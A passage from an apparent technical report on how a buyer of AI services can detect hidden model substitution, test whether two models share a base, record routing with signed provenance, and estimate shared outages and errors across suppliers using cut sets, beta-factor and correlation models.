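| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |

A relay that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna would almost always pass the test. Luna's training data is more recent than Astra's, so questions about recent events do not distinguish them. The real detection rates may be lower than those in the table, because the researchers measured them with the same substitute answers they had used to choose the questions. The test raised no false alarms when they replaced no answers, but they checked this on only two sets of official answers.

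Wu and colleagues stress that their test cannot identify the model behind a relay. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to identify the model by comparing a service's answers with stored profiles of known models. It also estimates what share of requests a substitute handles. Its main experiments use 16 models from ten families. A substitute with no stored profile would be harder to identify.

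Unofficial services can also affect research. The audit *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found 17 of them used in 187 academic papers, and 45.83% of the endpoints it examined failed an identity check, according to Guan (2026) in *AEX*. The audit warns that a service that passes may still not be faithful, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sampled.

### Do two products share a model?

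The insurer's two assistants are harder to compare than two APIs, because each vendor's instructions and documents also affect the answers. The insurer could ask both vendors to run the test prompts without this added material, though it would have to trust them to do so.

A test that finds no difference between two models does not prove they are the same, because it may have used too few answers or the wrong prompts. Similarity is more useful for deciding which models to investigate. *TokenPrint* (2026) runs each model on 250 inputs and maps which models resemble each other, so that researchers can choose pairs for closer study.

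Kim and colleagues measured how often models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard made the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the business-software company Writer, both missed about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these, all but about four. Even the two closely related Llama models on the leaderboard agreed less often, at 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models.

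Several explanations are plausible, but chance is not one of them. One company could have fine-tuned or called the other's model, or trained its own model on the other's answers. Both could have started from a third model. The leaderboard might also have recorded one model's answers twice. The answers alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, and only some of them involve descent.

A customer of both companies would have good reason to ask whether Writer had used a Google model at any stage, and should record the link as unknown until one of them answered. Even without knowing the cause, the customer could see that the models were poor checks on each other, because comparing their answers to those 3,100 questions would have revealed only about four mistakes.

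### Testing descent from the weights

A tester who has the weights of two models can get much better evidence. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call two models independent if their training began from separate sets of random weights. By this definition, a fine-tune is not independent of its base model, but two models trained separately on the same data are, even if they share many mistakes.

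The test relies on the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units. These are small parts of the calculation inside each layer, each with its own row of weights. Reordering them consistently does not change the model's answers. Training from a new random start would put similar units in unrelated positions, but fine-tuning usually leaves them where they were.

The tester pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other. In a fine-tune, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In an independent model, the pairs are in no particular order. A rank correlation measures the difference:

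r = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₕ²) / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is how far unit i's partner is from position i. The correlation is close to 1 for a fine-tune and usually close to 0 for an independent model. The test converts the correlation into the probability that a match at least this strong would occur by chance, then combines the results from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The probability of a chance match was too small for the computer's standard number format to represent. The test classed the original Llama and Llama 2 as independent, although Meta made both. It also found no sign of descent between two models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random starts.

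The test can still detect that one model derives from another after extensive further training. It linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2 even though Llemma had trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2. A vendor that fine-tuned a model on 100,000 claims of 2,000 tokens each would use 200 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number in Llemma's additional training.

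*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that several older methods gave misleading results when models were trained further on different kinds of text, because the methods partly measured the subject of the text rather than ancestry. The paper's own method still identified the right descendants after further training on simple stories or computer code.

A developer who wants to hide a base model can defeat the simple test by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that pairs the units twice, using two sets of weights that must stay in the same order as each other for the model to work. If the models are related, the two pairings agree even after reordering. This test also recognised related models after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were used in smaller models.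 Its error rate is not mathematically guaranteed, but it behaved as expected on 141 pairs of independent models.

Similar weights alone are not enough to show that one model was derived from another. *modelDNA* (2026) cites one measure on which unrelated models correlate at roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and derived models at more than 0.9. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) also found a pattern that independently trained models share, which its test has to separate from what is specific to each model. Undocumented merges, in which a developer combines the weights of several models, are still difficult for methods that reconstruct whole family trees.

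Distillation is a more important gap for the insurer. If one vendor trained its model on another model's answers, the two models could share the same mistakes even though their weights looked independent. If both vendors keep their weights private, the insurer cannot run the test, but an outside auditor could, as with confidential lists of suppliers.

### What answers cannot reveal

If Anthropic moved Claude from a data centre in Memphis to one in Virginia, a tester could not tell from its answers where it had gone. The answers also would not reveal which companies supplied the training data. Changing either the chips or the inference software can slightly alter a model's token probabilities, so a tester could not reliably tell which chip was in use. Tests run on a normal day would also miss a fallback model that a product uses only during an outage.

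### Signed records of the path

Cryptographic signatures could provide some of the missing evidence. In Guan's proposed system, AEX, a customer's program asks for a signed record with each answer. The provider calculates short digital fingerprints of the request and the answer, then signs both. The customer's program recalculates the fingerprints from its own copies. They will not match the signed ones if a relay has altered either text without permission. A gateway that the customer allows to alter requests can add a signed receipt for each change.

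The signature shows which company vouched for an answer, but not which weights or chips produced it or whether the provider added hidden instructions. A dishonest signer could also sign a false record. Guan has tested a prototype only with simulated services.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes a way to control and record how a gateway routes requests. The customer specifies which providers and models the gateway may use and when it may switch. For example, a customer might require the gateway to try Claude first and allow GPT only after a timeout. Software in a sealed area of the gateway's processor enforces these rules and signs a record of every attempt, including the provider, model name, internet address and reason for any switch.

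A signed record could also protect the insurer's cross-check by allowing the vendor's software to warn the clerk if one assistant switched to the other's provider during an outage. The prototype completed 30 live requests, but none tested switching because each had only one permitted route.

The customer still has to trust the provider, because the gateway can record that it requested Claude Opus 5 but cannot verify which model responded. The customer also has to trust the software in the sealed area because, as Xie and colleagues point out, attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless.

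A provider could go further by running the model itself in a sealed area and publishing a fingerprint of its weights. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest protection against hidden substitution. When they ran a small Llama model this way on an Nvidia H100, it processed 2.9% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and 15% less with a single request. If two products had the same fingerprint, the insurer would know they used the same weights. Related models could still have different fingerprints, because even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint.

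This approach requires trusting the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's word. If both of the insurer's providers used Nvidia's system, a flaw in it could make both sets of proofs unreliable.

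## How much protection is left once shared causes are counted?

Once staff have mapped what each product depends on, they can work out which combinations of failures would leave the insurer with no working product, and roughly how often to expect them. Engineers developed the methods for doing this for nuclear plants and other industrial systems, where a backup pump doesn't help if the valve it shares with the main pump fails.

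### Which failures stop everything?

Suppose the insurer can choose among three products. Product A sends requests through gateway G to a model on host H1. Product B uses the same gateway, but its model runs on host H2. Product C's model runs on H1, and the product calls it without a gateway. B and C also screen requests with the same safety classifier, S. Each vendor runs its own copy of S, so if one copy crashes, the other product keeps working.

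If the insurer buys A and B, it loses both when gateway G fails, so G is a single point of failure for that pair. H1 is a single point of failure for A and C. B and C share no component that can stop them both, so they are independent for loss of service.

With all three products, no single failure stops everything. But G and H1 together do, because G stops A and B while H1 stops C, and so do H1 and H2 together. Each pair is a minimal cut set, which *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) defines as a smallest combination of component failures that causes the outcome in question. "Smallest" means that every failure in the set is necessary. G, H1 and H2 failing together would also stop all three products, but that set is not minimal, because the products would stop even if H2 kept working. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member.

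On a larger map, staff can find the cut sets with simple algebra, writing + for "or" and × for "and". A stops if G or H1 fails, B stops if G or H2 fails, and C stops if H1 fails, so

everything stops = (G + H1) × (G + H2) × H1

Multiplying out the first two brackets gives G×G + G×H2 + H1×G + H1×H2. G×G is just G, since it is the same gateway. G×H2 and H1×G add nothing, because G alone already stops both A and B. That leaves G + H1×H2, and multiplying by H1 gives

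everything stops = G×H1 + H1×H2

| Products bought | Minimal cut sets for loss of service |
|---|---|
| A and B | G alone; H1 with H2 |
| A and C | H1 alone |
| B and C | G with H1; H1 with H2 |
| A, B and C | G with H1; H1 with H2 |

The last two rows are identical. An insurer that already has B and C gets no extra protection against these failures by adding A, because A works only when H1 is up, and C works then too. A would help only with trouble confined to one vendor, such as a bug in C's own software.

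To see how little that is, suppose each gateway, each host and each vendor's own software is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and all fail independently. B and C would be down at the same time for about 1.3 hours a year. Adding A would cut this by 26 minutes, to 0.9 hours.

The cut sets depend on the kind of failure. If S wrongly refuses a claim, B and C both refuse it, so S alone is enough to make that pair fail, even though the two products lose service independently of each other. The clerk could still use A.

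Adding a second and third product protects against outages but increases the risk of theft. If all three products process the same claims, an intruder can steal the claims by breaking into any one of G, H1 and H2. If each has a 1% chance of a break-in every year, an insurer that used only C would face a 1% annual risk from H1. With all three products, the risk is almost 3%.

### Adding the causes that nobody mapped

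The calculation for A, B and C assumes that the map is complete and that separate components fail independently. If 5% of C's downtime came from an unmapped cause that also stopped B, the two would be down together for another 4.4 hours a year, more than three times the 1.3 hours calculated from the map.

The beta-factor model allows for such causes without naming them. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It splits each supplier's failures into those that affect only that supplier and those that affect all suppliers at once. Let q be the share of time that each supplier is down, and β the share of that downtime due to causes that stop every supplier. The chance that two suppliers are both down at a given moment is about

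βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the shared cause. The second is the chance that two unrelated failures overlap. For three suppliers, the second term is cubed instead of squared, and the first stays the same.

If q is 1%, one supplier is down for 87.6 hours a year. The table shows what a second and a third supplier achieve.

| β | Hours a year with both of two suppliers down | Hours a year with all of three suppliers down | Share of two-supplier joint downtime due to shared causes |
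|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0% |
| 1% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 5% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 85% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 8.8 | 93% |
| 30% | 26.7 | 26.3 | 98% |
| 100% | 87.6 | 87.6 | 100% |

The 10% row is the first section's example, in which two suppliers share a tenth of their downtime. A third supplier would cut downtime by only another 0.7 hours a year. To cut it further, a buyer has to find and remove a shared cause, because a fourth or fifth supplier exposed to the same causes would make almost no difference.

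Shared causes can account for most joint downtime even when β is low. This happens when βq is greater than ((1 − β)q)², which simplifies to β > (1 − β)²q. When β is small, (1 − β)² is close to 1, so the condition is roughly β > q. For suppliers that are down 1% of the time, shared causes account for most joint downtime once they make up about 1% of each supplier's downtime.

More reliable suppliers reach that point sooner. If each is down only 0.1% of the time and β is still 10%, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year, compared with about 32 seconds if they were independent. A buyer who assumed independence would underestimate this shared downtime by a factor of a hundred here, compared with a factor of ten in the table's example.

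### Where the model is too simple

Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the beta-factor model assumes a common cause makes every channel fail. A channel is one of several components that can do the same job, such as one of the insurer's suppliers. Many real causes disable only some channels. For example, a surge in demand at 9:30 in the morning may overload one provider and only slow another down.

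The binomial failure rate model, which William Vesely proposed in 1977, allows for this by giving each supplier only some chance of failing when a shared shock occurs. Suppose shocks are happening 0.2% of the time and each supplier has a 50% chance of being down during one. Shocks then cause the same share of each supplier's downtime as in the 10% row of the table, but two suppliers are down together for about 5.2 hours a year instead of 9.5, and three for about 2.3 instead of 8.8. Adding a third supplier therefore cuts the time all suppliers are down together by almost three hours a year. The beta-factor model's estimate is cautious for two suppliers, but it can understate the benefit of a third.

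The model also treats the suppliers as equally reliable. When they are not, analysts often use the geometric mean of their failure rates, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider adequate only if the rates are similar. If one supplier is down 0.1% of the time and the other 10%, the geometric mean is 1%. With a β of 20%, the model would give a shared downtime of 0.2%, which is impossible because the better supplier is down only 0.1% of the time.

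An idle backup needs a different q because nobody notices when it breaks. A failure that only a test can reveal has lasted, on average, half the interval between tests by the time someone finds it. If the key for a vendor's unused direct connection stops working about once every two years, and staff test the connection once a year, it will be broken about a quarter of the time. With monthly tests the figure is about 2%, and with daily tests it is less than 0.1%. Testing more often doesn't remove a cause that breaks both routes at once, though it may reveal the problem before an outage does.

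### How many claims will both assistants misread?

For shared error, staff can replace β with the failure correlation between two models, written φ. If each model is wrong on a share q of the claims,

P(both wrong) = q² + φq(1 − q)

The first term is the joint failure rate expected if the two models failed independently. The second, a covariance, measures how far they tend to fail on the same claims. Ghanem splits the risk the same way for a model that writes software and another that checks it. A flaw escapes both at a rate equal to the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance.

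Suppose the insurer's assistants each misread 1% of 100,000 claims, and φ is 0.3. Then

P(both wrong) = 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00307

The second assistant correctly reads about 693 of the 1,000 claims that the first one misreads, so the clerk's comparison is worthwhile. But both assistants misread the other 307, about 30 times the ten that the insurer would expect if the models were independent.

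The clerk catches some of the 307 claims because the two summaries get them wrong in different ways. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If the summaries share mistakes at that rate, the clerk will miss about 184 of the 307 claims.

Correlations do not transfer well between tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a φ of 0.916 between the failures of two copies of one small model, on tasks where each copy failed more than a third of the time. Applied to the insurer's 1% error rate, that figure would mean about 917 shared mistakes in 100,000 claims, but nobody has shown that φ stays the same on a much easier task.

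φ also has a ceiling when one model is better than the other. If the first assistant misreads 1% of claims and the second misreads 5%, φ cannot exceed about 0.44, even if the second assistant gets wrong every claim that the first does. A buyer who saw 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 might think that more than half the protection was left, when the second assistant was in fact catching none of the first one's mistakes. It is safer to report the plain count as well: of the mistakes the first assistant made, how many did the second also make?

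Ratios have the opposite problem. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected under independence, so 1 means independence. He calls this ratio ρ, which other writers use for correlation. With a φ of 0.3, the ratio is about 31 if each model fails 1% of the time but only 1.5 if each fails 38% of the time. A large ratio may reflect rare failures as much as strong dependence.

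When failures are rare, the correlation between suppliers' failures (φ) almost equals the fraction of their downtime that they share (β), so suppliers that share a tenth of their downtime have a failure correlation of about 0.1.

### What five models are worth

If the insurer asks several models to estimate the cost of a repair and averages their answers, a third formula applies. The effective number of models is

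n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. It gives the number of independent models whose average would be as precise. Five models with an average correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of models can be worth more than two independent ones.

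The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each model's errors have variance σ², the average of n independent models has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between the models' errors multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Suppose each model's estimate has a standard error of $500. Averaging five independent models would reduce it to $224. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five would reduce it only to $387, and averaging a thousand would reduce it only to $354.

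Buyers should not use the effective number to estimate the chance that every model fails, because groups of models with the same effective number can differ in how often they all fail together. Suppose each of five models is wrong on 10% of claims, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. In one possible pattern, all five are wrong together on 5.5% of claims and exactly one is wrong on another 22.5%. In a second, exactly four could be wrong together on about 9.2% of claims and exactly one on about another 13.3%, so all five are never wrong at once. Both patterns have the same error rates, correlations and effective number. In the second, some model always has the right answer, but a majority vote would reject it when the other four are wrong. To learn which pattern applies, staff have to count how often all five models fail on the same claim.

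### Estimating β from a few bad days

Staff can estimate β by listing one supplier's outages over several years and marking those whose cause also stopped the other supplier. If the first supplier had 20 outages in three years, and the causes of two of them also stopped the second, the estimate is 2/20, or 10%.

Two shared outages out of 20 give only a rough estimate of how often outages are shared. A standard 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If each supplier is down 1% of the time, both could be down together for anywhere from about 2 to 28 hours a year. Even if none of the 20 outages had been shared, the interval would extend to 17%, or about 15 hours a year, so three years without a shared outage is weak evidence that two suppliers are independent. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points on either side of 10% would take nearly 400 outages, or almost 60 years at this rate,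 and the suppliers would have changed their hosts many times by then.

Staff also have to decide which outages count as shared, and incident records often do not settle it. The link between Claude's and Grok's outages on 3 September 2026, for example, is doubtful. If one of the insurer's two shared outages were equally doubtful, β would be 10% if staff counted it as shared and 5% if they did not, and the estimate of joint downtime would be 9.5 or 5.2 hours respectively.

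Rausand and Lundteigen say that engineers still have no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure. One well-known definition, from Smith and Watson in 1980, excludes cascades, in which one failure causes the next. It would therefore exclude the failure of a provider overloaded by customers switching from a failed rival. The insurer should still count that failure, because it would leave the insurer without a working assistant.

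Counting outages can also understate β, which in the model is the share of downtime due to shared causes. If each of the two shared outages lasted three times as long as each of the other 18, shared causes would account for 25% of the supplier's downtime. Joint downtime would then be about 22 hours a year instead of 9.5.

Estimates can also be too high. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that uncertainty about common causes can lead analysts to overestimate them. It singles out how analysts group components, which they usually do by similarities such as manufacturer, maintenance or environment. An insurer could make the same mistake by assuming that two providers fail together because both rent from Amazon, even if they use separate regions and rarely share an outage.

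### Judgement and checklists

When records are too sparse, engineers often use checklists. Humphreys proposed one in 1987 that grades a system from worst to best on eight factors, including how well its components are separated, how similar they are and how well staff follow procedures. Adding up the scores and dividing by 50,000 gives β, which ranges from 30% for the worst possible system to 0.1% for the best. Procedures carry the most weight, followed by separation.

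The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a longer checklist of 37 questions. It gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for the computers that control a safety system, and 1% to 10% for its sensors and for the valves and other equipment that act on their signals. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores seem arbitrary, that some questions are hard even for designers to answer, and that making one or two improvements may not change β at all.

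Neither checklist was designed for AI suppliers, so an insurer should not copy the scores. It could use the headings to compare two possible pairs of suppliers, since a pair with different hosts, software and maintenance schedules should have a lower β than a pair that shares all of them. If each supplier is down 1% of the time, Humphreys's full β range of 0.1% to 30% corresponds to 1 to 27 hours of joint downtime a year, which is about as wide as the range from the insurer's own 20 outages.

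The estimate of β should exclude known shared components. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish explicit modelling, which includes each known cause separately in the calculation, from implicit modelling, which uses a single figure such as β for the remaining causes. If the insurer knows that A and B share gateway G, it should use the gateway's own outage record and remove gateway outages from the list it uses to estimate β, so that it doesn't count them twice.

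### Reporting a range

Reporting only "9.5 hours a year" would hide nearly all of this uncertainty. It would be more useful to tell the insurer's managers: "We expect both suppliers to be down together for between 2 and 28 hours a year. Our best estimate is 9.5 hours, based on two shared outages out of 20." Staff should also explain which outages they counted as shared and whether they measured the shared portion by number of outages or by hours of downtime.

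The range depends on the model being roughly right, and collecting more data will not reveal that it is wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, for systems of AI agents, an interval based on the wrong model of how failures are related narrows around the wrong value as data accumulates and eventually excludes the true one. If analysts instead assume nothing about how failures are related, two suppliers that are each down 1% of the time could be down together for anything from 0 to 87.6 hours a year. This range is certain to include the true value but is too wide to help with most decisions, though it shows how much of the answer comes from the model.

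Shared errors are easier to estimate than shared outages, because the insurer can check old claims instead of waiting for something to fail. Suppose staff check 1,000 claims and find three that both assistants misread. The 95% interval for the rate of shared mistakes is about 60 to 870 per 100,000 claims. If they check 10,000 and find 30, the interval narrows to about 200 to 430. They should repeat the check whenever the model behind either assistant changes.

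### When a shared component cancels diversity

Using several providers doesn't protect a buyer against a given failure when one shared component can disable or mislead all of them. On the invented map, G can cut off service from both A and B, and S can cause wrong refusals in both B and C.

When shared causes dominate joint failure, adding more suppliers exposed to the same causes makes almost no difference, but the second supplier may still be very useful. With a β of 10%, shared causes account for 93% of joint downtime, yet the second supplier covers 89% of the hours when the first is down. With a β of 90%, it covers only about 10% of them. A buyer therefore needs to know both how much downtime the second supplier covers and how much of the rest comes from shared causes.

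The same test applies to tampering as to error. An intruder in gateway G could alter the summaries from A and B in the same way, and only C would contradict them. The test does not apply to theft, because a second supplier cannot recover stolen claim files and so adds no protection that a shared component could remove. The risk of theft depends on how many companies hold the files, and each new supplier adds at least one.

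## When is it worth removing a shared dependency?

Separating two suppliers may require the insurer to give up the best host or the most accurate model, pay staff to look after another system, or send its claim files to one more company. Whether separation is worthwhile depends on which failure it prevents and how often that failure would otherwise happen, and sometimes sharing is the better choice.

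### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that several decision-makers can do worse after each adopts an algorithm more accurate than its own judgement, even without an outage, an attack or any other shock.

In the main example, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. The evaluators are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but both firms get the same ranking from it. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available, and candidates accept any offer.

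Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. An evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires under the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models. In this model, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| This firm uses | The other firm uses its own evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
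|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| The algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 2.236, slightly less than the 2.241 each would get if both used their own evaluators. The firm that hires second does worse because it takes the next name on the same list instead of using a separate evaluation. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. This happens 12.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% when both use their own evaluators.

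Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this result follows from two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other models do not. In one standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one example with 15 candidates, sharing is better than using separate rankings of equal accuracy.

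The loss in the table is only about 0.25%. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%. They can also construct cases in which hiring goes from a gain to a loss, because workers can cost more than they produce. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the firms do better by sharing it.

### Do shared algorithms shut more people out?

Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of sharing, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which concludes that the most common objections to a single algorithm fail and that the others are not decisive.

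The best-known objection to employers sharing a hiring algorithm is that someone rejected by one will be rejected by all. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. With a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next, whereas with separate rankings, a person whom every firm ranks second can end up with nothing.

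Sharing may still change who is left out. If the shared algorithm ranks everyone from one ethnic group last, the whole group may go without jobs, while separate algorithms might have different biases. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude the entire group, while separate ones still could through an unlucky combination of choices. Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect either arrangement to exclude more groups than the other.

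This reply is weaker for interviews than for jobs. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, far more applicants got no interview when every employer used the same model. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an interview usually has little value unless it leads to a job, though they accept that it can give an applicant practice and confidence.

Another objection is that a single algorithm might reduce people's agency, their ability to improve their own chances, by leaving a rejected applicant with no way to do better elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm would take account of new qualifications, and that making many applications favours people with time and money. Critics could also worry that applicants would have only one algorithm to game, but an applicant can also study and game one algorithm when firms use different ones. There are therefore arguments from agency both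 for and against a single algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate algorithms chose better people than one shared algorithm of the same accuracy. A single algorithm that averaged the separate estimates did best, but they acknowledge that building one may be impractical. Separate algorithms can also discover more over time, because a shared one that always picks the candidate it rates highest may never learn that it underrated someone else.

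### From hiring to outages and break-ins

Sharing a dependency can increase the total harm, because the argument about a fixed number of jobs does not apply to outages or shared errors. If both of the insurer's assistants stop at ten o'clock, nobody else gains a working assistant in exchange. If both misread the same claim, that does not make them read another claim correctly. Hedden and Raghavan similarly limit their own conclusion, noting that a shared ranking could exclude more actors from film awards, because every jury can honour the same actor.

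Spare computing capacity is more like a fixed number of jobs. If a large provider fails and its rivals can take only some of its customers, the insurer's reserved place with a rival may leave another buyer without one. The reservation helps the insurer but does not reduce the number of buyers without service.

Averaging several algorithms also works less well for outages and break-ins. A combined service that waits for all its models stops when any one of them stops. Whoever runs the service can read everything sent to it, so it has the same weakness as a gateway.

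The argument about gaming comes closest to covering compromise, because an attacker who defeats one popular program can try the same method on all its users. The security expert Bruce Schneier helped make this case against Microsoft's dominance in 2003, but by 2010, in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he thought it too simple. Companies that run the same program have different firewalls and settings, so one attack rarely reaches them all. Running two systems also takes more expertise, and Schneier argued that experts can make one system far safer than less skilled staff can make two.

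*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommends a compromise, which is to keep one program but automatically vary its copies so that an attack that works on one may fail on another. This could protect inference software, but if a model learned something false in training, all its copies would still share the error.

### When a shared host is the better choice

Suppose two suppliers use one host that is down a fraction h of the time. Both are then down for that same fraction. If they use separate hosts, each down a fraction h′ at unrelated times, both are down for h′ × h′. The shared host is better only if

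h < h′²

If each separate host is down 1% of the time (h′ = 1%), the shared host must be down less than a hundredth as much, which is 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

Separate hosts are rarely fully independent, which makes it easier for a shared host to be the better choice. If separate hosts share a tenth of their downtime, both are down 0.108% of the time, or about 9.5 hours a year. A shared host would be better if it were down for less than that, which a very good host might achieve.

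The comparison changes again when the insurer needs both assistants at once, as it does when the clerk checks large claims. With separate hosts that are each down 1% of the time, at least one assistant is unavailable 1.99% of the time. If both assistants share one such host, the figure is 1%. Sharing therefore roughly halves the time when the clerk cannot compare summaries, but it leaves the insurer with no assistant at all 1% of the time. Separate hosts are still better if large claims can wait a few hours.

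Each extra supplier that holds the same files adds to the risk of data theft. With three suppliers, each with a 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 2.97%, so a single supplier would be safer if its own risk were lower than that. The insurer could instead give each supplier a third of the files. A breach would still be almost three times as likely as with one supplier, but it would expose only a third as much. But no supplier could then take over another's claims without first receiving the files.

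### A more accurate model or a more independent one?

The same choice arises for mistakes. Suppose the insurer's main assistant misreads 1% of 100,000 claims, and the insurer is choosing a second assistant. The stronger candidate also misreads 1%, and its failures have a correlation of 0.3 with the main assistant's. The weaker candidate misreads 3%, with a correlation of 0.1.

| Second assistant | Claims both misread | Claims only one misreads |
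|---|---|---|
| Strong, correlation 0.3 | 307 | 1,386 |
| Weaker, correlation 0.1 | 200 | 3,600 |

If the clerk misses every claim that both assistants misread, the weaker assistant lets the clerk catch 107 more mistakes. But the clerk also has to resolve 2,214 more disagreements, about 21 for each extra mistake caught. At ten minutes each, that is about three and a half hours of work per extra mistake. This may be worthwhile for million-dollar claims but not for small ones, such as those for broken windows.

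Two models trained on the same data may be less independent than the buyer expects. In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold warn that running several models gives "false security" unless they are trained on independent data. Suppose one claim in 1,000 involves a houseboat, and two vendors train on the same 1,000 old claims. The chance that neither model was trained on a houseboat claim is 37%. If each vendor has its own 1,000 claims, the chance falls to 13.5%. Dividing one set of 1,000 between them would leave it at 37%, because the total is still 1,000 claims.

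Dividing the data can help with other mistakes, though. Cohen and colleagues point to a theoretical result that two models trained on separate halves of the data make fewer joint errors, on average, than one model trained on all of it and used twice. The result assumes that some rule available to the models is always right, and they leave models built on a shared base to future work. An insurer whose vendors both fine-tune Qwen could try giving each vendor different past claims, but it would need to test whether this reduced their shared mistakes.

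### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model of different descent | Withdrawal of a single model; faults from a shared base | Shared web data; possibly the same host | Testing, another contract and sometimes lower accuracy |
| A different host | Outages of one building, region or cloud | The model's mistakes; its withdrawal everywhere | Another account and another company holding the files |
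| A direct path around the gateway | The gateway's outages; its access to requests sent directly | The provider's failures | A separate key, some code and regular tests |
| An open model run in-house | Providers' outages and withdrawals; outside access to the files | The base model's faults; flaws in inference software | Hardware and skilled staff |
| A simpler non-AI method | Every AI supplier | Failures of the insurer's own systems | Less useful results |
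| Manual work | Every AI supplier | Staff shortages and human error | Staff time |

How much a second host helps depends on why the first one fails. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, inference software and operations. A second host should be unaffected by most infrastructure failures at the first. But both hosts can fail in the same way if they run the same inference software, or if staff copy a wrong setting to the second.

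The hardware for an in-house model can be cheap. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* that one $2,000 graphics card can run a small open model such as Qwen3-30B, while Kimi K2 needs 16 larger cards costing $240,000 in total. They put the small model's speed at 180 tokens a second. If the insurer handles 400 claims a day and each summary is 300 tokens long, one card could write a day's summaries in about 11 minutes, plus the time to read the files.

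However, the small model is less accurate. Qwen3-30B scored 70.7% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 85.4% for GPT-5. Both are 2025 models, so the insurer should compare current ones on its own claims. Pan and colleagues also leave out staff and maintenance costs. They estimate that small models pay for themselves within about three months, but this assumes that the machine replaces a paid service. A machine used only during outages saves nothing on ordinary days.

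Running the model may also be harder than choosing it. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open models and attributed the main difficulties to the surrounding software, settings and installation rather than to the models. An insurer that runs a model without skilled staff could have outages more often than a provider would.

A non-AI method can be a basic program that copies the date, amount and policy number from each claim form and uses a keyword search to find likely exclusion clauses. It would not write a summary, but it would save the clerk some searching. It would make different mistakes from a language model, so the insurer could run it every day as an extra check on amounts and dates.

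Manual work is practical if most claims can wait. During a four-hour outage, the insurer would receive about 200 claims. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time. If only one in ten is urgent, the urgent claims would take five hours, which two clerks could manage during the outage.

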